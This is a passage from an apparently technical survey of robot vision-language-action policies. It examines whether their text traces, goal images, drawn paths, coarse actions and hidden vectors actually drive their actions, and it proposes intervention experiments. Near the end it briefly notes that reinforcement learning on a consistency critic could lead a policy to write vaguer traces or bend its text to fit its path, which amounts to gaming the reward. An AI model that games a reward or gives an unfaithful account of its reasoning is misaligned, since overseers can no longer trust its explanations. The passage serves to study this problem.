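| Object | Which object goes in the basket, though each scene has only one task | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Both kinds of wrong text did by far the most harm on the Goal suite. In the Object suite, the instruction names the object to move, but a policy can learn from the scene alone which object to pick up, because each of the ten scenes goes with one task.

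On Spatial, the two bowls differ only in their positions relative to other objects. The claim that matters is therefore where the correct bowl is, and changing "bowl" to another name doesn't directly test that.

Results on other policies support this reading of the suites. *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of eleven earlier policies on LIBERO-Plus. With reworded instructions, eight of the eleven scored lower on the Goal suite than on any other. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, completed 99.0% of these tasks on Object and 53.2% on Goal.

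The structure of the suites can't explain every difference. Swapping names reduced performance more on Long than on Object, even though the image leaves less ambiguity about the task on Long. The three smaller drops are slight enough that the insertion procedure might account for much of them, if the earlier experiments used the same one.

### How far the results agree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the results are compared on the same claims. Trinh and colleagues found that object names mattered most. TRUST mainly corrected claims about grasping and the next action, and it made object names slightly less accurate. The names were already correct 94.4% of the time, so they had little room to improve. If DeepThinkVLA mainly uses its trace to identify the target, correcting the other claims shouldn't improve success much.

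It's also plausible that the policy would ignore claims about grasping, because the Stanford team's version has a wrist camera. Its image can show whether the gripper is holding anything, but not which of several possible goals the person wants.

The two studies also differed in the instructions they gave the policy. Trinh and colleagues found their largest effect, the 47.8-point recovery, when the instruction was wrong and only the trace identified the goal. The Stanford team left the instruction intact, so the policy could get the goal from it even if the trace was gibberish. A fair comparison uses the 20.8-point drop that Trinh and colleagues found when they swapped the trace but kept the instruction correct. They measured this only on LIBERO-Goal, and goal tasks made up about a quarter of the Stanford team's 1,509 episodes.

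But one of the Stanford edits did change object names, and it had no visible effect. If the 100 episodes were spread evenly over the four suites, Trinh and colleagues' results would predict a drop of about 8 points, but the Stanford interval allows a drop of at most 5. A sample with hardly any Goal tasks would fit both results, since Trinh and colleagues' average drop on the other three suites is 4.7 points. The Stanford team doesn't report how many episodes came from each suite.

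The results for meaningless text are harder to reconcile. Random text lowered success by 11.7 points on average in *DeepThinkVLA*, but gibberish raised it by 4 points in the Stanford test. The interval for the Stanford result excludes any drop larger than 1 point. Leaving out Goal would reduce the expected drop to 3.5 points, which is still outside that interval. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, random tokens reduced performance less than swapped names did.

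These teams may have generated their random text differently. Random words that include object names could do more harm than nonsense strings. The DeepThinkVLA team suggests that the policy follows a trace when one is present and falls back on the image when it's missing. That would explain why masking had so little effect in their tests, and why success barely changed when *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* emptied the traces. It would also explain the Stanford result if the policy treats gibberish as a missing trace, but then it's unclear why the policy didn't treat the first team's random text the same way.

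The teams may also have tested different versions of the policy. The Stanford team used the version trained with reinforcement learning, while Trinh and colleagues mention only a released checkpoint. If reinforcement learning taught the policy to succeed despite wrong traces, that version would be less sensitive to random text. This would be the opposite of what the DeepThinkVLA team claims. Nobody has tested it by making the same edits to the traces of both versions.

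### A smaller policy that fails without its plan

Lee and colleagues found a much larger effect in CoTinyVLA, a policy with 0.9 billion parameters. It writes a plan once per episode. Before each chunk of eight actions, it writes a short note with the current step of the plan, the gripper's state and the next movement. Replacing the plan with an empty or contradictory one lowered success by 40 to 45 points.

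Trinh and colleagues cite this as further evidence that corrupting a policy's text can harm its behaviour. It's good evidence that CoTinyVLA relies on having a plan, but weaker evidence that it follows what the plan contains. If the robot carries out the plan, a contradictory one should do much more harm than an empty one, yet the harm differs by at most five points. The notes also refer to the plan by step number, so removing the plan may disrupt the notes.

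Leaving plans out of training lowered the policy's success on the Spatial part of LIBERO-Plus by only 1.3 points, from 87.6%. Leaving out the short notes lowered it by 2.2 points, and leaving out both lowered it by 3.4. Training with plans evidently made the policy depend on them without making it much more successful. DeepThinkVLA also learned from traces, but masking them hardly lowers its success, so a policy trained on such text doesn't necessarily depend on it.

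### The experiment that would decide

The two teams' edits need to be compared on the same tasks, with the same version of DeepThinkVLA and a corrected insertion procedure. LIBERO-Goal is the best place to do it. With the instruction intact, an experimenter would insert one of these traces at every decision:

- the policy's own trace, unaltered
- a trace that names a different object present in the scene
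- a trace with the grasp state or next action reversed
- gibberish

The experimenter would score both the original goal and, where the scene allows it, the goal implied by the new name. Running the same comparison with an instruction that doesn't identify the goal would show how much the policy relies on the trace in that case. Repeating the comparison before and after reinforcement learning would test the DeepThinkVLA paper's main claim.

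If success falls even when the policy's own trace is inserted, the insertion procedure caused at least part of the 20.8-point drop. If changing the object's name in the trace sends the robot to the newly named object, but reversing claims about the grasp has no effect, both teams are right about the kind of claim they mainly studied. If neither edit has an effect while the instruction is intact, the trace is at most a backup for a missing or wrong instruction.

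The experiment wouldn't need to be large. In Trinh and colleagues' data, the drop in performance from swapping a trace varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 14 points. With that spread, ten tasks are enough to detect an average drop of about 12 points, but detecting a drop of 5 points would take about 60 tasks. Their whole study took about 140 hours on a single graphics card.

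## Intermediate steps made of images, paths or hidden vectors

Some policies predict images, paths or hidden vectors before they act, because text such as an object's name doesn't specify how far an arm should reach. Changing an object's name in DeepThinkVLA's text trace can lower its success rate, and experimenters can test these other steps the same way, by replacing them.

| Intermediate step | What the policy learns it from | A replacement that would test direction |
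|---|---|---|
| Picture of the scene a moment later | The real later frame | A picture with a different outcome |
| Depth map, then a path across the image | Another model's depth estimates and the gripper's recorded path | Points that lead to a different object |
| Rough sequence of actions | The demonstrator's actions | Rough actions from another episode |
| Hidden vectors (lists of numbers inside the network) | Usually the action alone, sometimes text or depth as well | Vectors from an episode with a different target |

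The papers that introduced these policies rarely include such tests. Most of their evidence comes from retraining a policy without the step, which can't show whether a policy trained with the step uses it.

### Pictures of the goal

In *CoT-VLA*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a 7-billion-parameter policy that generates an image of how the scene should look a little later. It then predicts ten actions from the current image, the instruction and this goal image. Later frames of a video serve as the goal images in training, so nobody has to label them, and the team could also train the image prediction on ordinary videos with no robot actions.

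When the policy learns to act, it receives the true later frame as input. Two frames together provide a lot of information about the movement between them, so training strongly encourages the policy to use the goal image, just as it encouraged ECoT to use phrases like "move left". At run time, the policy has to rely on a frame it generated itself, which may be wrong.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much such errors reduced success on two unfamiliar tasks, in which the robot had to move a toy vegetable to a particular book. They recorded one demonstration of each task and gave the policy goal images from it instead of the ones it generated. Success rose from 20% to 60% on one task and from 0% to 40% on the other. Each task had five trials per condition, so the combined totals were one success in ten with generated images and five in ten with recorded ones. If the choice of image made no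 difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the recorded images would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

The result suggests that better goal images would make the policy more successful. But the true images, like the human corrections to ECoT's traces, contained information that the policy had failed to work out. A stronger test would give the policy a goal image with the vegetable on the wrong book and check whether the arm puts it there.

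The team also ran an ablation on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal. They started with a plain policy on the same base model, then added action chunks, a change in how action tokens attend to one another, and finally goal images. Each addition raised success, though the paper shows the size of each gain only in a chart. Goal images add a training objective, new content and 256 extra image tokens per decision, and the ablation can't separate their effects. Training a version whose "goal" is always a copy of the current frame would control for the extra tokens.

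Goal images gave no clear overall advantage on unfamiliar tasks. On a real WidowX arm, CoT-VLA averaged 61% and OpenVLA 59% across four kinds of shift, with ten trials each. CoT-VLA scored 15 points higher when object height varied and 10 points lower in clutter. Zhao and colleagues attribute its losses to failed grasps caused by action chunking. The two policies also differ in base model and pretraining, so this isn't a matched comparison. Generating the images makes CoT-VLA seven times slower on average.

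### Depth and drawn paths

Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, have their policy generate 100 tokens that encode a depth map, then up to five points that mark the gripper's path across the image. With d for the depth tokens and p for the path, the policy has the form

π(a, p, d | o, l) = π(d | o, l) · π(p | d, o, l) · π(a | p, d, o, l)

The last factor includes the image o, so the policy can still predict the action directly from the image. Depth Anything V2, a depth-estimation model, supplies the depth targets. A vision-language model locates the gripper in every frame of a demonstration, and the policy learns to predict the gripper's path from the current frame to the end.

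A user can also draw a path on the camera image. To test this, the team gave MolmoAct an ambiguous instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", with a clean and a dirty bowl on the table. When the policy planned a path to one bowl, a user drew a path to the other. MolmoAct scored 75% over 15 trials, 33 points more than when people tried to redirect it with words. The score includes partial credit for progress, so it isn't exactly how often the robot followed the drawn path.

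A drawn path can therefore steer the robot in the intended direction, at least when the instruction leaves the choice open. This doesn't show that the policy follows the path it predicts for itself. In steering mode, it generates no depth or path tokens and acts directly on the marked image:

π(a | o⁺, l)

Here o⁺ is the camera image with the line drawn on it. The team separately trained the policy to follow drawn lines, using 10.5 million examples with the demonstrator's real path drawn on the image. The policy could follow every drawn line and still ignore its own path tokens.

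Those tokens should be easy to test, because the path is only a few pairs of coordinates. An experimenter could leave the image unmarked, replace the points that lead to the clean bowl with points that lead to the dirty one, and see where the gripper goes. The experimenter could also change the depth tokens to make the bowl appear higher. If the policy uses them, the gripper should close higher up.

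The paper's main text reports no test of MolmoAct without depth or path. Its ablation instead removes a stage of training on household data. The results under unfamiliar conditions compare MolmoAct with other models. On a real arm, MolmoAct made 23.3% more progress on average than π0-FAST when the instructions, positions or objects changed or when irrelevant objects were present.

Lee and colleagues cite a difference of less than one point between standard and altered scenes in the SimplerEnv simulator as evidence of robustness. The difference was that small only for a version further trained on data from the robot being simulated. Without that training, success dropped from 70.5% to 59.3%.

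The later policy in Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), *MolmoAct2*, saves time by predicting new depth tokens only where the scene has changed. The team reports that this version outperforms the same policy without depth reasoning. However, reusing old tokens could let an error in an unchanged part of the scene persist over many decisions.

### Rough actions before precise ones

The policy in *ACoT-VLA* works out a rough movement before a precise one. A small network generates 15 coarse actions, each covering two time steps, and the final action network uses them to produce ten precise actions. During training, the final network receives coarse actions taken from the demonstration itself. These contain much of the answer, so training strongly encourages the network to rely on them. But the network also receives hidden features extracted from the vision-language model, which it could use instead.

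ACoT-VLA tested whether extra parameters or computation could explain the benefit by training several versions on LIBERO-Plus with the language model's weights frozen. Each version refines random noise into actions over a set number of steps.

| Version | Parameters in the action networks (millions) | Refinement steps | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise actions only | 300 | 10 | 75.7 |
| Precise actions only, larger network | 600 | 10 | 74.9 |
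| Precise actions only, larger network | 600 | 20 | 75.1 |
| Coarse actions first | 300 + 300 | 5 + 5 | 83.9 |
| Coarse actions first | 300 + 300 | 10 + 10 | 83.7 |

Doubling the size of the action network and the number of steps didn't help. With the same resources, predicting coarse actions first gained almost nine points. The language model's weights were frozen, so learning to predict coarse actions can't have improved it either. This is a better control than most papers on robot reasoning provide.

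This still doesn't prove that the content of the coarse actions matters. The coarse-action network has its own access to the vision-language model's features, so adding it gives the final network another source of visual information. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could mirror the coarse actions or replace them with those from another episode, then check whether the precise actions change to match.

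Enlarging the coarse-action network to 500 million parameters lowered success to 80.9%. The team thinks the larger network overfitted and its biased trajectories caused errors in the final network's output. If so, the final network follows the coarse actions, but the success rate alone can't confirm this.

Most of the gain came on tests that changed the camera, starting pose or sensor noise, while success with altered instructions fell by 0.7 points. However, these policies had trained on altered scenes. When *ACoT-VLA*'s policy trained only on standard LIBERO, it scored 86.6% on LIBERO-Plus, against 85.7% for π0.5, but scored 3.2 points lower than π0.5 when the camera moved.

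The paper's comparison on VLABench is better matched, because both policies were trained on the same data for the same number of steps. The average progress score rose from 43.1 to 47.4 with coarse actions. It rose by 7.2 points with unseen textures but fell by 3.8 on tasks that need common-sense knowledge. A rough movement can't convey what an object is for, so some loss on those tasks is unsurprising.

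### Hidden vectors

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, use an intermediate step that nobody can read. Their policy generates up to two vectors, which they call thoughts, and compresses each into a code of 128 numbers. It then expands the codes again and uses the result to predict its actions. The thoughts have no labels. Training minimises

L = L_action + L_code + 0.1 · L_verify

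The first term is the error in the predicted action. The second keeps the codes accurate enough to reconstruct the thoughts and makes the codes' overall distribution resemble a standard Gaussian. The third requires a second copy of the policy to predict the same action from the same codes.

Wu and colleagues write that this check makes the reasoning "operational rather than decorative", but the loss doesn't guarantee that, because the second copy also receives the image and the instruction. It could predict the action well while ignoring the codes, and L_verify would be just as low. The copy also isn't independent of the first policy, since its weights are a running average of that policy's weights over roughly the last 170 training steps. A stricter loss would reward the codes only for improving on a prediction made without them.

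The team tested the method's parts on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the appearance and position of objects, the wording of instructions and the tasks themselves. The scores below are success rates in per cent, and the last column covers 3,200 episodes.

| Version | Objects in new positions | Changed tasks | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.3 | 37.1 | 64.0 |
| No thoughts | 32.5 | 28.6 | 60.6 |
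| Thoughts without the second copy's check | 32.4 | 28.1 | 60.5 |
| Thoughts without Gaussian codes | 30.2 | 24.9 | 59.2 |
| π0.5 | 26.8 | 24.8 | 58.0 |

The policy did better with thoughts than without them only when training included both the Gaussian codes and the check. Thoughts account for 3.4 points of the full method's 6.0-point lead over π0.5, and the rest presumably comes from the method's different action decoder.

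Wu and colleagues retrained the policy for each row. Leaving out the thoughts also removed the compression network, two training losses and some computation, so the 3.4 points can't be credited to the content of the thoughts alone. Replacing the thoughts with constant vectors would serve the same purpose as the thinking tokens that Chen and colleagues tested.

On two real robots, the paper reports relative gains over π0.5 of 40.4% and 26.3% in the share of subtasks completed (19.8 and 15.6 percentage points). These gains include the effect of the new decoder.

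The team also plotted how the thoughts changed during an episode. In one episode, someone threw a pair of socks from the left side of the table to the right while the robot was working. The thoughts first followed the pattern for socks on the left, then moved towards the pattern for socks on the right. The thoughts matched the change in the scene, but this was not an intervention on the thoughts alone, because moving the socks also changed the image. Wu and colleagues describe some of their plots as diagnostic rather than as proof of a mechanism.

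#### Zeroing, noise and exchange

The simplest intervention on a hidden vector is to set it to zero, but the result can be misleading. If the vectors follow a standard Gaussian in 128 dimensions, nearly all of them have a length close to √128, or about 11.3, so the action network would rarely have seen anything like a zero vector. A drop in success might only reflect the unfamiliar input, as it can when an experimenter deletes a text trace.

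A random draw from the same Gaussian is a better filler because it has a normal length but contains no information about the scene. If success falls with random codes, the policy needs codes that suit the scene. Adding gradually more noise to the real codes would show how precise they have to be.

Neither test is designed to change the robot's behaviour in a particular direction. To do that, an experimenter needs to swap codes between episodes that differ in known ways. Wu and colleagues' recordings include pairs of instructions carried out from the same starting scene, such as putting either of two objects on a stove. If codes recorded under one instruction make the robot reach for that instruction's object when it has been given the other instruction, the codes influence the choice of target.

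The object should also be in a different place than in the recording. When Grant and colleagues inserted recorded activations into π0.5, the arm went to the object's old position, so an exchanged vector may contain a place to reach rather than the target's identity.

### Whether decoded words explain a hidden vector

Some researchers try to make hidden reasoning readable by turning it into text. Wu and colleagues consider their method close to two other policies with hidden reasoning, Latent Reasoning VLA and Fast-ThinkAct, both from 2026. Fast-ThinkAct's full title describes its approach as "verbalizable latent planning", meaning a plan in hidden vectors that a model can put into words.

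*DualCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a policy with two sets of such vectors. One set learns to match the features of a depth model, and the other is trained as a prompt from which a frozen language model has to produce the written reasoning. Both sets then guide the network that generates the action.

This training ensures that the vectors contain enough information for the language model to reconstruct the text, but not that the action network uses that information. Suppose the decoded text depends on a hidden vector h only through u · h, and the action only through v · h, where u and v are perpendicular. Moving h along u would change the text from "left" to "right" without changing the arm's movement. Both losses could still be low, since one scores only the text and the other only the action.

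Decoded text, like a probe, can therefore reveal information that the policy never uses. The language model may also fill gaps with plausible guesses. To check for this, an experimenter could decode vectors from unrelated scenes and count how many of the resulting claims also fit the current scene.

A decoder is more useful for designing an intervention. An experimenter could find a vector that decodes to "move right", insert it into an episode where the policy's own vector decodes to "move left", and measure the robot's movement. Taking the new vector from a real episode is safer than adjusting the old one until its text changes, because a small adjustment might change the decoded text without affecting the policy.

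### The trade-off between speed, checking and explanation

Two hidden vectors take far fewer steps to generate than 256 image tokens or 100 depth tokens. Coarse actions also add little computing time, and *ACoT-VLA*'s additions raised the time per decision only from 91 to 112 milliseconds. But a hidden vector contains no explicit claim that a person could compare with the scene or the robot's movement.

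Paths and coarse actions are much easier to check. If a predicted path ends at the mug but the gripper goes to the glass, the distance between the two endpoints measures the mismatch, without a language model to judge it. A person could also reject a bad path or goal image before the robot moves. As with text, though, a close match wouldn't prove that the path caused the movement.

Steps closer to the action also explain less. If a final network only refines coarse actions, those actions would easily pass the causal test, but they show only where the arm is about to go. A text trace might show that the robot chose the glass because it misunderstood "the one for hot drinks", which the coarse actions can't show.

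It's unclear whether any of these steps helps generalisation more than text does, because none of the comparisons above trains the same policy on the same data with text in place of the image, path or vector. *ACoT-VLA*'s tables list π0.5 as guided by language but don't show whether it wrote out subtasks in these tests. The closest to a matched comparison is the ERVLA team's test on VLABench, where paths given as image coordinates helped and written plans didn't.

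## Training and selecting for actions that follow the reasoning

Making a policy's actions follow its reasoning trace more closely should help when the plan in the trace is right but the arm does something else, and hurt when the plan is wrong. Whether it improves generalisation therefore depends on which error is more common in unfamiliar situations. Four recent methods try to do this, all with reported gains, but most of the evidence concerns task success or agreement between trace and action, not what the policy does when someone replaces its trace.

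### Trying out several actions for one plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on LIBERO demonstrations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled with text plans. After training on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, the policy's plans for those tasks were always correct. Most failures came from actions that didn't carry out the plan, such as grasping the cream cheese when the plan called for the soup, so a tighter link between plans and actions should help.

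Their method, SEAL, leaves the trained policy unchanged and repeats three steps for each part of the plan:

1. The policy writes what to do next, such as "pick up the soup", and generates ten different action sequences for it.
2. SEAL runs each sequence in its own copy of the simulator until the policy is ready to update its plan.
3. GPT-4o compares images from before and after with the text and decides whether the robot did what the text called for. SEAL executes the first sequence that passes.

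The table shows success rates in per cent, over 50 attempts per task, for policies trained on all of LIBERO's long and short household tasks.

| Test | π0, no reasoning | Reasoning, no selection | Reasoning with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Rephrased instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84 | 91 | 98 |
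| New camera view and background | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 16 | 38 | 53 |

Reasoning alone helped with new wording and new combinations but not with a new camera view. Selection helped on every test, and its largest gain, 20 points, came with the new camera view.

That gain may come more from the simulator than from the plan. SEAL can try ten actions in an exact copy of the test environment before committing to one. Once GPT-4o accepts a sequence, SEAL sets every copy to the state where that sequence ended, so its predictions are never wrong. All the experiments took place in simulation. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and either would make mistakes.

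None of the baselines had the same advantage. V-GPS, the other selection method, uses a learned value function to choose among short action chunks without simulating the results. A fairer control would give plain π0 ten simulated attempts and have GPT-4o judge them against the original instruction. The difference between that control and SEAL would measure how much the plan contributes.

Selection also can't supply an action that the policy never generates. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 25% chance of success, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. SEAL reached only 45% with the new camera view, so its candidates probably tend to fail in the same way, or GPT-4o often misjudges them. With a policy trained on only the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, the success rate on new combinations was 16% with SEAL and 18% without selection.

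Trying ten candidates raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. That average doesn't show the longer wait for each GPT-4o query, which takes seven to ten seconds in the background. A real robot would have to wait for GPT-4o's answer before it moved.

### Keeping the reasoning that predicts the action

SEAL changes which action follows a plan. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, by Ganai, Luo and colleagues, instead changes what the policy reasons about. Its LIBERO-90 traces contain up to seven kinds of text: a plan, a list of visible objects, the current subtask, a movement phrase, the gripper's position, and explanations of the subtask and the movement. Some of this text may distract the policy, so the team developed a way to find which kinds help predict the demonstrator's action.

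The method first creates several traces for each demonstration, leaving out each kind of text with a probability of 20%. One model is then trained in two roles. As the "prior", p, it receives the image and instruction and generates a trace and an action, as it would at run time. As the "posterior", q, it also receives the recorded action and generates a trace that explains that action.

For each demonstration, the team samples several traces from q and gives each one a weight. In the notation used earlier, with a as the recorded action,

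w(z) = p(a | z, o, l) · p(z | o, l) / q(z | a, o, l)

The first factor is high when the trace makes the recorded action likely. The remaining ratio is low when the model would be much less likely to write the trace without seeing the action. Suppose two traces both give the recorded action a probability of 0.5. If the first is equally likely with or without knowledge of the action, its weight is 0.5, and if the second is five times as likely once the model knows the action, its weight is 0.1. The method picks one trace at random in proportion to the weights, so it would choose the first five times as often. The final policy trains on the chosen traces.

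Ganai and colleagues also prove what the weights favour on average. For a kind of reasoning R, they define its information benefit as

ΔI = D(p_data ‖ p without R) − D(p_data ‖ p with R)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted actions are from the demonstrators'. ΔI is positive when including R brings the predictions closer. The expected log-ratio of the average weights with and without R equals ΔI, so selection favours the kinds of reasoning that improve prediction.

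On LIBERO-90, selection favoured movement phrases, gripper positions and subtasks, while lists of visible objects appeared in only about 20% of the selected traces. The final policy succeeded more often than one that wrote all seven kinds of text, and used half as many tokens. In a separate experiment on object lists, the share of traces that named only relevant objects rose from 0.03% to over 25%.

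Across several robots, the paper reports a 28% gain in manipulation success, a 101% gain in navigation scores and a 21% reduction in a collision measure. The baselines are policies that reason about everything available, so some of the benefit may come from removing distracting text, as happened when Lin and colleagues shortened their driving traces. The headline figures also don't separate familiar from unfamiliar situations, and LIBERO-90 tests only familiar tasks.

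The weights provide some evidence about whether the action depends on the trace, because they compare the probabilities that the same model assigns to the same action under different traces. But they come from the intermediate model, not the final policy. They also use only the demonstrated action, so they can't show whether a trace calling for a different action would lead the robot to take it.

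### Traces that explain what an action should achieve

Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, argue that the usual kinds of reasoning omit the reason for an action. They fine-tuned π0.5 on traces like those in ECoT and, separately, on subtask labels. In both cases, the action expert attended mostly to the image and very little to the text. They treat this attention pattern as a diagnostic, not proof.

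Their traces link the current state to an intended effect and an action. If the task is to put a marker in a pot, the current state might be that the marker is still on the table and the robot has to hold it before moving it. The intended effect is a stable grasp, and the action is to continue towards the marker. The trace also includes what to avoid, such as tipping the marker over, and whether the task is complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote such traces for about 1.2 million frames of DROID, an existing dataset of robot-arm demonstrations.

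With these traces, the action expert attended more to the text. Yet when π0.5 had trained only on traces that matched the demonstrations, giving it a conflicting trace for the same image changed its predicted action very little. The team therefore replaced about 5% of the training traces with ones that contradict the demonstration and added a penalty:

L = max(0, m − |â − a|)²

Here â is the action the policy predicts from the contradictory trace, a is the demonstrated action, and |â − a| is the average difference between them. The margin m is 0.3 on the policy's normalised scale. An average difference of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.04, and a difference of 0.3 or more gives no penalty.

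This penalty encourages a large total effect but not directed movement. The contradictory traces only rule out grasping the target, so the policy can avoid the penalty by stopping, backing away or reaching for any other object. Since these traces all begin with "Do not grasp the", the policy could even learn to react to that phrase alone.

The team also adapted Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, an NVIDIA model that predicts future images along with its actions. This model already produced different actions when given conflicting traces, so the penalty brought no measurable gain and the team left it out. The larger language component in Cosmos3 may explain the difference.

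The next table gives success rates in per cent on two simulated benchmarks that neither policy trained on. Each RoboLab-120 task comes with a vague, default or specific instruction.

| Test | π0.5 | π0.5 with ARC | Cosmos3-Nano | Cosmos3-Nano with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, vague | 15.2 | 45.1 | 20.6 | 44.9 |
| RoboLab-120, default | 28.0 | 45.3 | 36.8 | 48.8 |
| RoboLab-120, specific | 28.1 | 45.0 | 39.7 | 51.2 |
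| MolmoSpaces | 17.8 | 45.0 | 39.0 | 57.6 |

On 50 further tasks that the team designed to require reasoning, π0.5 gained 46.8 points and Cosmos3-Nano gained 50.0. On a real robot arm, π0.5 gained 82.2 points over 28 tasks, with three attempts per task.

These are large improvements on unfamiliar tasks. On RoboLab-120, π0.5 gained 29.8 points with vague instructions and 16.9 with specific ones, which suggests that the traces supply details missing from the instruction.

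However, the traces used in the tests came from a separate vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by default, rather than from the robot policies. It wrote new traces from the camera images as the robot worked, about once a second in one real episode. Puthumanaillam and colleagues chose this arrangement because the policies' own language components were less reliable at writing traces than at using them. As with the larger planner for Gemini Robotics 1.5, the gains show that a policy can benefit from a stronger model's reasoning, but not that its own reasoning generalises.

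In one baseline, the unmodified π0.5 also had help from an external model, GPT-5.5, which divided each instruction into subtasks. But GPT-5.5 planned only once per episode and skipped any subtask that ran out of time, while ARC's trace writer kept observing the scene. A closer control would have the same external model update a plain subtask on the same schedule. Because the traces come from outside the policy, it would also be easy to change the object or intended effect in one and see where the arm goes.

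### Whether better driving came with better reasoning

Foutter and colleagues ask whether training should reward faithful reasoning directly. They first compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. For each pair of reasoning traces, an annotator judged whether the two differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. They separately checked which version had the smaller path error, both sideways and along the road.

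Reinforcement learning reduced the sideways error most reliably when it also improved the trace. But the later version often had the smaller error even when the trace hadn't changed, when neither trace matched the scene, or when the earlier version's trace was better. The earlier version did better in only one category, where the traces differed and both were wrong about the scene.

The team calls the link between reasoning and path quality inconclusive, which is fair, especially since some of the six categories must contain few samples. The ratings also can't show that the policy ignored its traces, because reinforcement learning might have taught it to turn the same correct sentence into a better path. Nguyen and colleagues found much better evidence on that question in their replacement experiments, where Alpamayo 1.5's speed depended on its text.

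### A chain from observation to action

In Foutter and colleagues' ideal policy, each stage of reasoning depends only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

The scene description z₁ comes from the image and leads to a justification z₂, which leads to a named manoeuvre z₃, such as "yield" with "lane keeping". The manoeuvre then determines the path a, which has 24 waypoints over six seconds. With this structure, each link can be checked separately, and the team chose five checks.

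| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image to scene description | The text mentions a red light that isn't there |
| Scene description to justification | The car yields to a pedestrian missing from the description |
| Justification to manoeuvre | The justification calls for stopping, but the manoeuvre is "pass" |
| Manoeuvre to path | The manoeuvre is "turn left", but the path goes straight on |
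| Justification to path | The justification calls for slowing down, but the path speeds up |

The last check goes beyond neighbouring stages. It catches a path that fits the named manoeuvre but not the reason given for it.

Each of the five checks scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The consistency of a trace is the product of these scores, so one failure reduces it to zero. The team argues that a faithful policy must always score 1 if the checks are judged perfectly. In its proof sketch, neighbouring stages must agree because the policy generates each one from the previous one, and stages further apart must agree because information can pass between them only through the stages in the middle.

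Consistency isn't sufficient, because the path can still bypass the trace. The sketch doesn't fully establish that consistency is necessary either, because it assumes that a stage which depends on the previous one also agrees with its meaning. A policy that always steered left on reading "turn right" would depend entirely on its text and still fail the check. Similarly, Alpamayo 1.5's imaginary speed bumps influenced its driving even though they didn't match the image. The result holds only for a policy that describes the scene correctly and acts on words according to their usual meaning.

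### Turning the checks into a reward

The team trained a critic, Pinocchio, to estimate the probability that each check passes. Its training data came from 40,000 driving records. A quarter were held-out reference annotations, and a quarter were the driving policy's own outputs. Another quarter had one field swapped with that of a different record, and Gemini inserted a deliberate contradiction into each of the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled all the records.

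Four people also labelled 100 of the traces. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87%, but only 81% for the scene description and 78% for the justification.

In reinforcement learning, the policy's reward gives equal weight to its path error, Pinocchio's estimates and a term for correct formatting:

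r = −ADE + Σ log P(check passes) + r_format

The formatting term is +1 for a well-formed output and −10 for any other. Because the middle term uses a logarithm, one clear failure lowers the reward sharply. Five checks that each have an 80% chance of passing contribute −1.1 to the reward, while four at 95% and one at 5% contribute −3.2.

The team compared this reward with four alternatives, starting from the same supervised policy each time. They trained on American driving data, and the results below come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany. Gemini judged consistency, which the table gives in per cent.

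| Reward | ADE (m) | All five checks | Image to scene | Justification to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 6.117 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 43.2 |
| Low path error | 4.169 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Similarity to a reference trace and path | 4.282 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| Own trace makes own path more likely | 5.546 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 38.0 |
| Swapped traces make own path less likely | 4.196 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
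| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 71.1 |

Pinocchio produced the highest overall consistency, but its path error was about 16 cm higher than with training on path error alone. Its advantage was mainly in the checks that involve the path. It did worse than rewarding similarity to a reference on the first two checks, which cover the scene description and the justification drawn from it. The critic was also least accurate on those two checks, and the team suspects that the critic's errors carried over into the reward.

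Gemini's errors are harder to detect because it both labelled the critic's training data and scored the results. If its errors on the five checks were independent, all five verdicts would match the human majority only about 56% of the time. The 18-point gain over training on path error is probably too large for judging errors to explain. The 3.9-point lead over the best alternative is less certain, and a second judge, like the one in TRUST, would help to test it.

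A policy can also score better by writing less specific text. Gemini is prompted to pass the justification-to-path check when the justification is vague and makes no specific claim about movement, so reinforcement learning could make the text vaguer. It could also change the text to fit the path, when the aim was to change the path. Counting the testable claims in the traces before and after training would reveal the first problem, and replacing traces would reveal the second.

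Moving from held-out American scenes to German ones is a modest test of generalisation. It raised the path error by 42 cm for the policy trained on path error alone and by 47 cm for the one trained with Pinocchio, so more consistent reasoning did not make the paths generalise better.

### Why rewarding sensitivity barely raised consistency

The reward based on swapped traces is the only one of the five that uses a trace intervention. For the policy's own path a and trace z, and five traces z̃ₖ that call for another manoeuvre, the reward is

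r = tanh(10 · [p(a | o, z) − ⅕ Σₖ p(a | o, z̃ₖ)])

where p is the average probability per waypoint (a geometric mean). The reward is high when the policy finds its path likely with its own trace and unlikely with the others.

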